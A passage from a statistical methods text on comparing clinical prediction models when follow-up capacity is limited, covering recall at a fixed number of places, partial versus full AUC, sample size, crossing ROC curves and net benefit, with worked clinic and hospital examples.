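| 0 | 40 | 30 | 1.2 | −6 to 26 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 1.8 | −1 to 21 |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | 2.2 | 1 to 19 |
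| 30 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 to 16 |

Readers therefore can't judge the strength of the evidence from a published comparison that reports only 40 against 30. With counts this small, an exact binomial test is safer than z. Its p-value is the probability that a fair coin would split the a + b positives at least this unevenly, which is 0.10 for 20 against 10 and 0.04 for 15 against 5.

Checking whether the two models' separate confidence intervals overlap is no substitute for estimating the uncertainty of the difference. Recall is 0.40 for Model A (interval about 0.30 to 0.50) and 0.30 for Model B (about 0.21 to 0.39). These intervals overlap in every row of the table, including the last, where the evidence favoring Model A is strong.

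The quick check treats both lists of 100 as fixed. In another sample, the hundredth score would be different, and people near the cut-off would move on or off the list. The bootstrap allows for this. The check also assumes that each positive is independent of the others, which is doubtful if the clinic serves families or sees the same people repeatedly. Finally, it assumes that the clinic chose the models and the 100 places before looking at these results. If the check and the bootstrap give different answers, the bootstrap result is the one to report.

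### Whether a narrower range costs precision

Partial AUC can give weaker or stronger evidence of a difference than full AUC, although many researchers assume that it must be weaker because it ignores most of the negatives. Parodi and colleagues make this argument and support it with a comparison of the activity of two genes in 23 normal and 30 malignant ovarian tissues. The full AUCs, 0.625 and 0.839, differed significantly (p = 0.027), but the partial areas over specificities of 0.80 and above did not (p = 0.141). Partial AUC gave the stronger evidence in their own comparison of two tumour markers for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. The difference between the full AUCs was barely significant (p = 0.043), while the partial areas over the same specificities differed clearly (p < 0.001).

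Parodi and colleagues reconcile these results by looking at the shapes of the curves. They recommend testing full AUC whenever neither curve departs significantly from a regular, symmetrical shape. Such curves never cross, so the model with the larger full AUC also has the larger partial AUC, and the more powerful full-AUC test can replace the partial-AUC test. This reasoning holds if the curves do have that shape, but with 53 tissues a test could easily fail to detect a departure from it. When the curves cross, as the clinic's do, a significant result for full AUC may favour the model with the smaller partial AUC.

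Ma and colleagues, in their 2013 paper on the standardised area, found that widening the range can reduce or increase the uncertainty of a single estimate. Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015), in *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve*, compared two models whose curves do not cross, where full AUC ought to have the advantage. In their simulations, partial AUC had more statistical power when the curves were close to straight lines. For binormal curves that were less flat, widening the range often increased the difference between the areas more than proportionally, which favoured the wider range.

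An example shows why straight lines matter. Suppose one model puts 30% of positives at the very top of its list, another puts 20% there, and both order everyone else at random. After the initial jump, both ROC curves are straight and converge at the top right corner. If each model is tested on its own group of 100 positives and 900 negatives, the expected results are:

| Measure | Difference | Standard error | z |
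|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUC | 0.050 | 0.048 | 1.0 |
| Average TPR, FPR 0 to 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 1.5 |

Narrowing the range makes the standard error about 30% larger, but it almost doubles the difference between the models. The difference is smaller for full AUC because full AUC also includes the rest of the curve, where the ordering is almost entirely random.

Wechsung and Konietschke (2021), in *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves*, also found that tests of partial areas were often more powerful than tests of full AUC. They studied the two-way partial AUC, which limits both the FPR and the TPR, so their result doesn't apply directly to a range of FPRs alone. Their data on 146 patients screened for prostate cancer show how full AUC can miss a difference. The curves of three imaging markers were clearly separated in the middle of the plot but lay close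 together, in reverse order, at the edges, and the full AUCs did not differ significantly.

So the common claim is false as a general rule, though it holds for many pairs of smooth curves. A clinic can't know whether it holds for the two models being compared until it has the data. The clinic shouldn't choose the range for statistical power anyway, because a precise answer about thresholds it will never use is of little help.

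### How many positives and negatives

A study's total size says little about its precision in the operating range. For the TPR at a fixed FPR of f, the squared standard error is approximately

TPR(1 − TPR)/P + s² × f(1 − f)/N

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. The first term reflects chance in which positives are in the sample. The second reflects chance in where the negatives put the cut-off, and it is multiplied by the squared slope because a small shift in the cut-off changes the TPR a great deal where the curve is steep.

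For the normal distributions that Dodd and Pepe simulated, the curve at an FPR of 0.05 has a height of 0.45 and a slope of 3.2. With 50 people in each group, the positives contribute 0.0050 to the squared error and the negatives 0.0097, so recruiting more negatives would help most. With 200 negatives, their contribution falls to 0.0024. For Model A at an FPR of 0.10, however, the slope is only 0.64, and the 900 negatives contribute under 2% of the squared error. The clinic is short of positives, and adding negatives would barely reduce its error.

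*Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials* (2012) uses the same kind of split to compare two tests, including by partial AUC. If the squared error is v₁/P + v₂/N, the smallest total sample for a given precision has P/N = √(v₁/v₂). In the steep example, this is about five positives for every seven negatives. Researchers can set this ratio only if they recruit the two groups separately, and their sample then no longer reflects the natural prevalence.

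The uncertainty also depends on how many negatives fall inside the range. Of the clinic's 900 negatives, 90 are at FPRs up to 0.10, about 52 are between 0.067 and 0.125, and 9 are at FPRs up to 0.01. With 900 negatives, a cut-off set at an FPR of 0.10 in the sample has a true FPR of roughly 0.08 to 0.12. With 100 negatives, the true FPR could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16.

For recall at a fixed capacity, planning starts from the quick check. Let d be the share of positives that only one of the two models finds, and Δ the difference in recall that the study should be able to detect. An 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level requires about

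P = 7.85 × d/Δ²

| Difference in recall to detect | Positives needed if d = 0.20 | Positives needed if d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 157 | 236 |
| 0.05 | 628 | 942 |

The clinic's 100 positives are too few even for the easiest of these, which needs 236. At 10% prevalence, the clinic would need records for 2,360 people to get that many, a little over two years of its list. A difference half as large would require four times as many positives.

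Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for the sample size needed to estimate one model's recall or precision at a threshold. They generally suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. For a recall of 0.40, that requires 369 positives, whereas the clinic's 100 give an interval about 0.19 wide. This target helps in deciding whether a model is good enough to adopt, but it does not account for the overlap between two models, which a comparison depends on.

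The variance of the difference between two estimated AUCs, full or partial, is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so models that make similar errors are easier to compare. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated the sample sizes needed to compare two full AUCs with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Raising the correlation between the tests from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the required sample size by 49% for ratings on a coarse scale and by 68% for continuous scores. Detecting a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 required between 909 and 3,709 people per group, while detecting a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 required between 36 and 142. The formula they used for coarse ratings accepts FPR limits, but they set those limits to 0 and 1, so the figures do not apply to partial AUCs.

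Simulation is more flexible than any formula. The analyst generates many artificial datasets from assumed distributions, runs the planned comparison on each, and counts how often it gives a clear answer. In *Ready to ROC?*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025) provide an R package for this, ROCpower, that covers partial AUC. They urge researchers to decide first on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Suppose the clinic would switch models for five extra positives a year. An interval for Model A's lead that lay wholly above 5 would justify switching, and one wholly between −5 and 5 would show that the models are equivalent for the clinic's purposes. The interval of −1 to 21 does neither, because it is compatible with both a trivial difference and a large one. Calling it "no significant difference" would hide that.

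Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing a model on new data are too small to be reliable, and recommends calculating the sample size for the specific model and setting instead of following a rule of thumb.

### Optimism from trying many models or ranges

All these calculations assume one comparison, chosen in advance. Suppose instead that the clinic tests 20 models that would each find 40% of positives in the long run. With 100 positives, each estimate of recall has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors in these estimates were independent, the best of the 20 models would appear to find about 49% of positives. Testing models on the same people tends to make the errors correlated, and with a correlation of 0.8 the best model would appear to find about 44%. In the following year's data, that model would find about 40% on average.

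Trying several ranges also makes a false positive more likely. Five independent comparisons of equally good models have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Comparisons over overlapping FPR ranges are not independent, so the chance is lower, but it still exceeds 5%. The difference between WFNS and the blood marker S100β was significant at high sensitivity but not at high specificity, so the choice of range can change the conclusion. Robin and colleagues also tested whether the two curves differ anywhere along their length, which gave p = 0.004. Such a test avoids the search for a favourable range, but a significant result doesn't show whether the curves differ in the range where the clinic will operate.

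The pROC package compares two curves at a time and leaves any correction for repeated testing to the user. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so comparing three models in pairs would require p < 0.017 for each comparison. This is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated. Wechsung and Konietschke developed a less strict method for two-way partial areas. It uses the bootstrap to estimate how all the areas vary together, then sets a common threshold that keeps the chance of any false positive near 5% in large samples.

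Correcting the p-values doesn't correct the chosen model's inflated score, so the clinic needs to score the model on people who weren't used to choose it. With enough data, it can choose the model on one set of patients and report the result from another. With only 100 positives, it can bootstrap the whole search, choosing a model again in each resample and scoring it on the people left out, who are about 37% of the total.

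The same caution applies to training data. If the developers of Model A fitted it to last year's 1,000 patients and Model B came from elsewhere, comparing the models on those patients tests Model A on outcomes it was fitted to. Resampling the patients would still produce a standard error and a confidence interval, but the interval would be centred on a difference that is too favourable to Model A.

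## When full AUC and operating-range measures favour different models

Of the clinic's two models, Model B has the higher AUC, but Model A finds more positives with 100 places. If both models score the same people at the same time, this can happen only when their ROC curves cross. The clinic therefore needs to know where the curves cross and which side of the crossing it will operate on.

### When one curve lies above the other

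One ROC curve dominates another if its TPR is at least as high at every FPR and higher at some. The dominant curve has at least as much area beneath it over any FPR range, so neither full nor partial AUC can favour the other model. It also reaches any given TPR at the same or a lower FPR, so average specificity and average precision cannot favour the other model either. Because the capacity line slopes downwards, the dominant curve meets it at the same point or further up and to the left, which means the dominant model finds at least as many positives at every capacity.

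According to *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021), anyone would prefer the model with the higher ROC curve, whatever losses they attach to errors and whatever cut-off they use. The exceptions are measures that depend only on the order within a selected group. For example, the partial AUC in *FairPOT* can favour a model that finds one positive over one that finds 40.

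*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores used to warn hospital staff when a patient is deteriorating. A machine-learning score, eCART, had the highest AUC at 0.895, and the next best had 0.831. eCART also had the highest precision at any given sensitivity, across thresholds from 70% sensitivity to 99% specificity. On the same patients, higher precision at the same sensitivity means a lower false-positive rate, so eCART's ROC curve was above the others throughout that range. A hospital operating in that range could choose eCART for its accuracy without first working out its own capacity to respond to alerts.

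If AUC favours one model and the count at capacity favours the other, their ROC curves must cross, because each is higher somewhere. Curves with equal areas must also cross unless they are identical. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* gives the example of two electrocardiogram measures for a heart-rhythm disorder, both with an AUC of 0.74. One may be better at low FPRs and the other at high FPRs, so they are not necessarily interchangeable.

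Full AUC and operating-range measures can favour the same model even when the curves cross. If the clinic had 300 places, Model B would have the higher AUC and would also identify more positives.

### Locating the crossing

The clinic can find the crossing by counting positives. With 100 places, Model A leads by 40 to 30. Further down the list, Model A finds one more positive for every 15 people flagged (60 among 900), while Model B finds one for every 5.6 (50 among 280). Model B therefore gains 0.112 positives per extra person flagged and makes up the difference of ten after about 89 more people:

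100 + 10 / (50/280 − 60/900) = 189

The ROC curves give the same answer. Between FPRs of 0.078 and 0.333, the two lines are

Model A: TPR = 0.40 + 0.643 × (FPR − 0.067)

Model B: TPR = 0.30 + 1.957 × (FPR − 0.078)

The two ROC curves meet at an FPR of 0.159 and a TPR of 0.460. At that point the clinic has flagged 189 people, 46 positives and 143 negatives. The methods agree because two models with the same TPR and FPR flag the same number of people.

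| Places | Positives found, A | Positives found, B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 24 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 150 | 43 | 39 |
| 189 | 46 | 46 |
| 250 | 50 | 57 |
| 380 | 59 | 80 |

Model B has the higher AUC because its lead in these counts is larger than Model A's and covers more capacities, most of which the clinic will never have. For two models tested on the same people, the difference in AUC equals the average difference in recall over all capacities, divided by the share of negatives. This follows from Baranovski's account of AUC as an average over flagged fractions. Model A finds an average of 5 more positives than Model B over capacities up to 189, and Model B finds an average of 10.7 more over the remaining 811. Over all 1,000 capacities, Model B's average lead is 7.7 positives, or 0.077 in recall. Dividing by 0.9 gives the AUC difference of 0.086.

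A published table of counts can help narrow down where two models' curves cross, even when the curves themselves aren't available. In the flight-delay example from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the model with the lower AUC does better at 5,000 reviews a month and worse at 20,000, so the models' ranking reverses somewhere between those capacities.

### What makes curves cross

Model A identifies a small group of people at very high risk but gives no useful information about anyone else. It could be relying on one laboratory result that is extreme in a minority of positives and normal in the rest. Model B could be using many weaker signs, such as age and past admissions, which rarely identify anyone as very high risk but help rank people in the middle. Curves like these tend to cross because Model A's curve rises steeply at first, but the model cannot rank the remaining people.

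Curves can also cross because one model's scores vary more among positives. In the binormal model, a small b means that the positives are widely spread, with some scoring very high and others scoring among the negatives. If two binormal curves have different values of b, they cross exactly once, at the FPR where

Φ⁻¹(FPR) = (a₂ − a₁) / (b₁ − b₂)

Suppose the first curve has a = 1 and b = 0.7, and the second has a = 1.2 and b = 1. Their AUCs are 0.794 and 0.802, and they cross at an FPR of 0.25. At an FPR of 0.05, the first curve has a TPR of 0.44 and the second has a TPR of 0.33, even though the first has the lower AUC. When the values of a differ much more than those of b, the curves cross so close to a corner of the plot that the crossing has no practical effect.

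Estimated curves can also cross by chance. Two equally good models tested on 100 positives will usually produce curves that cross several times, especially at low FPRs, where a few high-scoring negatives determine the shape of each curve.

### Three hospital scores with nearly equal AUCs

Ratigan and colleagues re-analysed three early warning scores using ROC curves from Edelson's study. That study used records from seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system and defined deterioration as death on a ward or transfer from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The three scores had almost the same AUC (0.831 for NEWS2, 0.829 for NEWS and 0.828 for the Rothman Index), but Edelson and colleagues ranked NEWS ahead of the other two because it did better at the thresholds they compared.

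The re-analysis covered capacities from 0.5% to 70% of cases and minimum precisions from 10% to 60%. Ratigan and colleagues called a score the winner only if its partial VOROS, scaled to run from 0 to 1, was more than 0.01 higher than the others'. NEWS won at capacities above 5%, and each of the other two scores won at some lower capacities. The original ranking therefore depended partly on the thresholds chosen for the comparison.

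The re-analysis is stronger evidence that the limits matter than it is of which score suits which hospital. It assumes a prevalence of 4.6%, the share of hospital stays in which the patient deteriorated. But the ROC curves describe individual observations during a stay, and Edelson's figures imply that only about 1.1% of observations preceded a deterioration within 24 hours. At a NEWS threshold of 7, the TPR is 31.5% and the FPR is 1.5%. These rates would give a precision of about 50% at a prevalence of 4.6%, but Edelson and colleagues measured 19%.

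Their table also fits poorly with the re-analysis at low capacity. At the stricter of their two thresholds, each score flags about 2% of observations:

| Score | Observations flagged | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 1.8% | 31.5% | 19.1% |
| NEWS2 | 2.1% | 30.5% | 15.8% |
| Rothman Index | 1.9% | 27.9% | 16.6% |

NEWS detects the most deteriorations here while flagging the fewest observations, although the other two scores do better at low capacities in the re-analysis. The difference in prevalence may explain part of this mismatch, because prevalence affects the capacity and precision at each point on a ROC curve. A hospital choosing among these scores should repeat the comparison with its own records, counting alerts as its staff will receive them.

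### Significant by one measure only

Sometimes two measures favour the same model, but its advantage is statistically significant on only one of them. In Jiang's mammography comparison, the computer's advantage over the radiologists was significant for TPRs above 0.9 but not for full AUC. According to Carrington and colleagues, the researchers chose the high-TPR range because they considered finding cancers more important than avoiding unnecessary biopsies. Given that aim, the high-TPR result is the relevant one. The full-AUC result (p = 0.21) is compatible with a real difference that the study was too small to detect, so it doesn't show that the computer and the radiologists were equally good overall. Nor does it show that the curves crossed.

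In McClish's CT example, one reader's two curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but not over the range up to it. The scans probably came from a study by McNeil (1983), in which four readers interpreted 89 head scans twice, first knowing only the patient's age and sex, and several weeks later with a full neurological history. The average AUC was slightly but significantly higher with the history, at 0.977 compared with 0.944.

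McClish's two results are compatible because the range also includes FPRs below 10%, where the curves may be close together since both start at (0, 0). A service that will operate at exactly 10% FPR should use the first result, and one that may operate at any FPR up to 10% should use the second. Neither result shows which model is better above 10%, where the curves could still cross.

### A reversal caused by timing

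The readmission simulation by Mišić and colleagues produced a reversal unrelated to the shape of the ROC curves. It replayed 847 days of admissions under three weekly schedules, with eight places on each working day. It compared two logistic regression models, developed on earlier admissions, with two standard scores, LACE and HOSPITAL.

| Model | AUC | Readmissions found, Monday only | Monday and Wednesday | Monday to Friday |
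|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.854 | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| LACE | 0.737 | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.728 | 155 | 263 | 502 |
| HOSPITAL | 0.717 | 86 | 173 | 437 |

LACE ranked second by AUC but third under every schedule. The regression model without laboratory results found 70% more readmissions than LACE on the Monday schedule and 10% more on the five-day schedule. The two models' 95% intervals did not overlap on the Monday schedule (133 to 176 for the regression model and 67 to 101 for LACE), but they did on the five-day schedule.

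On the Monday schedule, the clinician saw almost the same number of patients with either model, 861 and 845. With LACE, about 10.8% of the patients seen were later readmitted, whether the clinic ran only on Mondays or five days a week. This makes sense because LACE can score patients only on the day they leave, and about 23 left on an average day, so the clinician was always choosing eight patients from roughly the same number. With the regression model, the share fell from 18% on the Monday schedule to 12% on the five-day one. When the clinic ran only on Mondays, the clinician could choose the highest-risk patients from everyone recovering in the hospital, and each extra day meant choosing patients at lower risk.

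Both regression models could score patients from the day surgery ended, so timing does not explain the difference between them. The model with laboratory results had the higher AUC and found more readmissions under every schedule. Its lead shrank from 66% to 34% as the number of working days rose from one to five, and both models would find the same number of readmissions if there were enough places to see everyone.

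These counts are of patients who were later readmitted, not of readmissions prevented. Mišić and colleagues assumed that a visit would prevent 10% of readmissions, but had not tried the programme on patients.

### Resolving a disagreement

When full AUC and the count at capacity favour different models, the clinic can work through five steps.

1. Plot both ROC curves and draw the capacity line for the expected number of places, along with the lines for the smallest and largest plausible numbers. Ratigan and colleagues also recommend showing such limits on the plot. For the clinic, the lines are for 80, 100 and 150 places.
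2. Find every crossing and convert it into a number of people flagged, using the prevalence expected in practice. The clinic's crossing is at 189 people when prevalence is 10%. With the same ROC curves, it would be at about 174 if prevalence were 5% and at 219 if it were 20%.
3. Estimate how uncertain the crossing is, by the bootstrap or by calculating an interval for the difference at several capacities.
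4. Compare the models across the plausible capacities. If the preferred model changes within that range, weight each capacity by its probability.
5. Report the capacity at which the preferred model changes, as well as the difference at the planned capacity.

The third step often shows that the crossing is imprecisely estimated. Suppose that with 189 places each model finds 46 positives, and 30 of these are found by both. Each model finds 16 that the other misses, so the standard error of the difference is √32, or about 5.7 positives. Near the crossing, each extra person flagged changes the difference by 0.112 positives, so an error of 5.7 positives moves the crossing by about 50 places. The upper limit for the crossing, two standard errors above the estimate, is about 290 places.

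The capacity at which the ranking reverses may have no lower limit. Model A's largest lead is ten positives, at 100 places, and if the models share 20 positives there, the 95% interval for that lead runs from −1 to 21. The records are then barely compatible with Model B being at least as good at every capacity. Model A is still probably the better choice for a clinic with 100 places, but a claim that the ranking reverses at exactly 189 places would be far too precise.

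Crossings are especially uncertain when two curves have similar shapes. In the binormal example, the values of b differ by 0.3, and lowering the second curve's a by 0.1 moves the crossing from an FPR of 0.25 to 0.37. If the values of b differed by only 0.1, the same change would move it from 0.25 to 0.63. *Crossing points in survival analysis sensitively depend on system conditions* (2018) describes the same problem for survival curves. It warns that tests which treat an estimated crossing as known can give overconfident results.

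The clinic can look for where the models clearly differ instead of relying on where the curves cross. *Determining a Range of False-positive Rates for Which ROC Curves Differ* (McClish, 1990) compares two tests' TPRs to find the FPRs at which they differ. The pROC package can also compare curves at a chosen specificity, as Robin and colleagues explain. The clinic could compare the models at each number of places and report where Model A is clearly better, where Model B is, and where the data don't show a clear difference. Separate intervals at each number of places don't support a claim about all of them together, because checking many points makes it more likely that a chance difference will look real.

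Suppose the clinic might receive funding for 300 places next year, and would otherwise have 100. Model A yields 10 more positives than Model B with 100 places, but Model B yields 12.4 more with 300. Model A has the higher expected number of positives unless the chance of funding exceeds about 45%. If the clinic could change models when the money arrived, it could use Model A for 100 places and switch to Model B for 300.

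When ROC curves cross, using both models can work better than choosing one. Carrington and colleagues describe the ROC convex hull, a boundary that includes results achievable by switching at random between two models. With 150 places, the clinic could randomly assign 82% of people to Model A, flagging those in its top band, and the other 18% to Model B, flagging those in its top two bands. It would flag 150 people on average and find about 47 positives, compared with 43 using Model A alone. Few clinics would want to assign patients to models at random, but the gain suggests that a new model combining both scores would be worth testing.

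### Reasons to report full AUC as well

Some researchers think AUC has little value once curves cross. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* describes AUC comparisons as meaningful only when the curves don't cross. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* cites authors who consider comparisons of crossing curves by AUC invalid, but also notes that many present AUC as a way to avoid the mistakes of comparing tests at a single threshold, particularly when curves cross. AUC is still a valid average when curves cross, but the model with the higher average may not be better at the threshold a service will use.

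An average over all capacities is useful when the capacity could change a lot. However, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* repeats the statistician David Hand's objection that AUC does not measure two models by the same standard, because each model's own scores set the weights on risk thresholds. Baranovski points out that this is not a problem for anyone who treats AUC purely as a measure of ranking. For the clinic, giving every flagged fraction equal weight would mean that 900 places are as likely as 100, which is a poor description of its staffing. Still, a developer who doesn't know who will use a model may have nothing better.

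A model may also be adopted by a site with more staff. If the clinic published only its results for 100 places, a hospital able to follow up 40% of its patients would not know that Model B might suit it better. The full curve would be more useful to that hospital than the AUC, but a large AUC difference in Model B's favour would at least be a reason to ask for the curve.

AUC also makes studies easier to compare, because they don't need to use the same operating range and AUC does not change with prevalence if the score distributions among patients with and without the event stay the same. But those distributions do change in practice, and the AUC of NEWS ranged from 0.784 to 0.870 across the seven hospital campuses in Edelson's study. The Rothman Index had the higher AUC at three campuses, NEWS did at three, and they tied at the seventh. AUC also depends on which observations are used. Edelson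 and colleagues repeatedly sampled one observation per stay, and they report that earlier studies that used every observation had lower AUCs.

Ratigan and colleagues would rather replace AUC with a measure that includes a hospital's limits than report both, because the two are suited to different questions and rest on conflicting assumptions. That is a good reason to decide in advance which measure will determine the choice of model. The clinic could use the number of positives found with 100 follow-up places, and publish the AUCs and full curves for readers with different capacities.

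## Accounting for costs and for what happens after a case is flagged

Model A's lead of 40 positives to 30 does not account for the harm from false positives, whose follow-up can worry people, lead to unnecessary tests and take up nurses' time. It also does not account for flagged people who decline follow-up. Several measures account for one or both, but they require more information from the clinic.

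### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale. Let w be the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. If a model flags T positives and F negatives among n people, then

net benefit = T/n − w × F/n

According to Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues, in *Hypothesis*, this is the most widely used measure of the clinical utility of medical prediction models.

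Suppose the clinic sets w at 0.25, which means that four false positives do as much harm as one true positive does good. With 100 places, the results are:

Model A: 40/1,000 − 0.25 × 60/1,000 = 0.025

Model B: 30/1,000 − 0.25 × 70/1,000 = 0.0125

A net benefit of 0.025 is equivalent to finding 25 positives per 1,000 people with no false positives. Flagging nobody scores zero. Flagging 100 people at random would find 10 positives and 90 negatives and score −0.0125, which is worse than flagging nobody.

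Clinicians often find it easier to choose w indirectly, by naming the lowest risk at which they would act. Flagging someone whose risk is r has an expected gain of r and an expected loss of w(1 − r), so it is worthwhile only if r is above w/(1 + w). A w of 0.25 corresponds to a risk threshold of 20%. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40% for advanced surgery, which correspond to values of w from 0.05 to 0.67. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, clinicians accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

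When experts disagree this much, analysts usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over the whole range of thresholds. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning*, a study of liver cancer after transplantation, compares each model with treating everyone and treating nobody, as is usual.

### What the harm of a false positive can change

If both models flag k people, then F is k − T, and the formula becomes

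net benefit = [(1 + w)T − wk]/n

The term wk is the same for both models, so it disappears from the comparison:

difference in net benefit = (difference in true positives / n) × (1 + w)

For the clinic, the difference is 10/1,000 × 1.25 = 0.0125. Because 1 + w is always positive, w affects the size of the difference but not which model is better. The nurses and the manager can therefore disagree about w and still agree that Model A is better with 100 places.

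However, w does determine whether each place is worth filling. The answer depends on the share of positives in the next group of people down the list:

| Next group to flag | Share who are positives | Worth flagging if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| A, top 100 | 40% | 0.67 |
| A, remaining 900 | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| B, top 100 | 30% | 0.43 |
| B, middle 280 | 17.9% | 0.22 |
| B, remaining 620 | 3.2% | 0.03 |

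When w is 0.25, only the top group is worth flagging under either model. If the clinic filled all 150 places, its net benefit would fall from 0.025 to 0.017 with Model A and from 0.0125 to 0.011 with Model B. The clinic should therefore leave 50 places empty, a choice it would never make if it considered only the number of positives found.

If the clinic can leave places empty, the models may flag different numbers of people, so w can affect which model is better. Suppose there are 300 places. When w is 0.10, the clinic should fill all 300 if it uses Model B, for a net benefit of 0.042, but only 100 if it uses Model A, for a net benefit of 0.034, so Model B is better. When w is 0.25, it should fill only 100 with either model, and Model A is better. If there are only 100 places, Model B is not better at any value of w.

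The value of w also depends on how well follow-up works. If follow-up helps positives half as much as the clinic expected, w doubles to 0.5. Model A's net benefit falls to 0.01 and Model B's to −0.005, so a clinic that had only Model B should flag nobody. Mišić and colleagues similarly repeated their readmission analysis with visits that prevented 5% or 20% of readmissions instead of 10%, and with different costs for the clinician's time.

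### Realised net benefit

An ordinary decision curve assumes that a service can follow up everyone above the risk threshold. With w at 0.10, the threshold is about 9%. Model A has 100 people above it and a net benefit of 0.034, while Model B has 380 and a net benefit of 0.050. Model B's advantage depends on following up all 380 people. With only 100 places, its net benefit is 0.023, below Model A's. Net benefit calculated without a capacity limit can therefore mislead the clinic in the same way as AUC, because it counts people the nurses will never see.

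Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, define realised net benefit as the net benefit that a service can achieve within its resources. They provide formulas for two kinds of limit and apply them to a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care. An absolute constraint is a fixed limit, such as three available beds. A relative constraint can be exceeded, but with a greater penalty for false positives. For example, a hospital might convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk.

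Suppose six patients have accurate risk estimates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%. If w is 0.25, the threshold is 20% and all six patients are above it. For a converted surgical bed, w is 1, so only the four patients with risks above 50% should get one.

| Beds available | Patients admitted | Expected true positives | Expected false positives | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.13 |
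| Three intensive-care beds | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.25 |
| Three, plus converted beds | 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.45 |

The three-bed limit reduces the hospital's total net benefit by 0.88. Converting beds recovers 0.20 of that, because admitting the fourth patient brings a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4. Admitting the fifth would do more harm than good. Dividing the last column by the number of patients scored gives the net benefit per person.

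The table assumes that the highest-risk patients get the beds. If the hospital instead gave its three beds to the first three of the six patients to arrive, and arrival order were unrelated to risk, the expected value would fall from 2.25 to 1.56. Singh and colleagues point out that a hospital can calculate realised net benefit before using a model for any patient, and so avoid a programme that it lacks the resources to run effectively.

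### The decision-analytic objection to partial AUC

Van Calster and colleagues (*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, 2025) object to partial AUC because whether a given FPR or TPR is tolerable depends on prevalence and on the other rate. For example, they say that a seemingly reasonable requirement of at least 90% sensitivity for finding cancers could require very different risk thresholds in different populations.

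The clinic's figures support this. With w at 0.25, a model does more good than harm only if

TPR > w × (N/P) × FPR = 2.25 × FPR

A model with a TPR of 0.40 can therefore have an FPR of up to 0.18, and one with a TPR of 0.90 an FPR of up to 0.40. If 30% of people were positives, the multiplier would be 0.58 instead of 2.25, and even flagging everyone would do more good than harm. No single FPR limit can represent the judgment that four false positives do as much harm as one true positive does good.

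They also argue that partial AUC mixes up discrimination with the consequences of errors. AUC measures only discrimination, whereas net benefit measures the consequences and requires the analyst to say how bad each error is. Partial AUC leaves out some thresholds because their errors would be too harmful, but without specifying how harmful they are.

They recommend reporting four things:

- AUC
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred
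- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome

The best reply is that follow-up capacity doesn't depend on the clinic's view of costs, since it has 100 places whatever value it gives to w. In *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management*, a qualitative study, one GP said that risk information is just another burden for practices with no capacity to act on it. Van Calster and colleagues accept that resource constraints may affect the choice of threshold, but their recommendations don't include a capacity limit.

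That omission could lead a clinic that followed their advice to choose the wrong model for 100 places. Model B has the higher AUC and, for risk thresholds between about 3% and 14%, the higher net benefit, so the clinic would favor it unless it also applied its capacity limit to the net benefit.

The reply justifies ignoring the part of the ROC curve that a service can't reach, but it is a much weaker argument for using partial AUC to do so. This is because capacity limits the total number of people flagged, not the FPR, and a fixed capacity gives each model a single operating point. Even when capacity varies, average recall over the expected capacities fits the problem better than partial AUC.

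If every place is worth filling, recall at k is enough, because it ranks the models in the same order as net benefit and doesn't require anyone to agree on w. If some places may be better left empty, the clinic needs realised net benefit.

The choice also affects how much calibration matters. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of ADNEX's risks by 100 would leave its AUC and partial AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The same error wouldn't affect which patients are seen by a clinic that always takes the 100 with the highest predicted risks, but a clinic that requires a predicted risk of at least 20% would take no one.

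### Combining costs with limits on precision and capacity

Ratigan and colleagues' partial VOROS adds costs to the feasible region, the part of the ROC plot that meets a minimum precision and a maximum capacity. It takes six steps:

1. Set the limits and the numbers of positives and negatives. The clinic has 100 places, a minimum precision of 28.6%, 100 positives and 900 negatives, which make the feasible region a small triangle.
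2. Set the cost of a false positive relative to the cost of missing a positive. This is w, or 0.25.
3. Draw lines of equal cost across the ROC plot. Their slope is w × N/P, or 2.25, and lines further up and to the left represent lower costs.
4. Find the cheapest point on each model's curve inside the region. For both models this is where 100 places are full, at (0.067, 0.40) for Model A and (0.078, 0.30) for Model B.
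5. Draw the line of equal cost through that point and measure the share of the region on the more costly side. It is 37% for Model A and 14% for Model B.
6. If the relative cost is uncertain, repeat the last three steps for a range of values and average the results.

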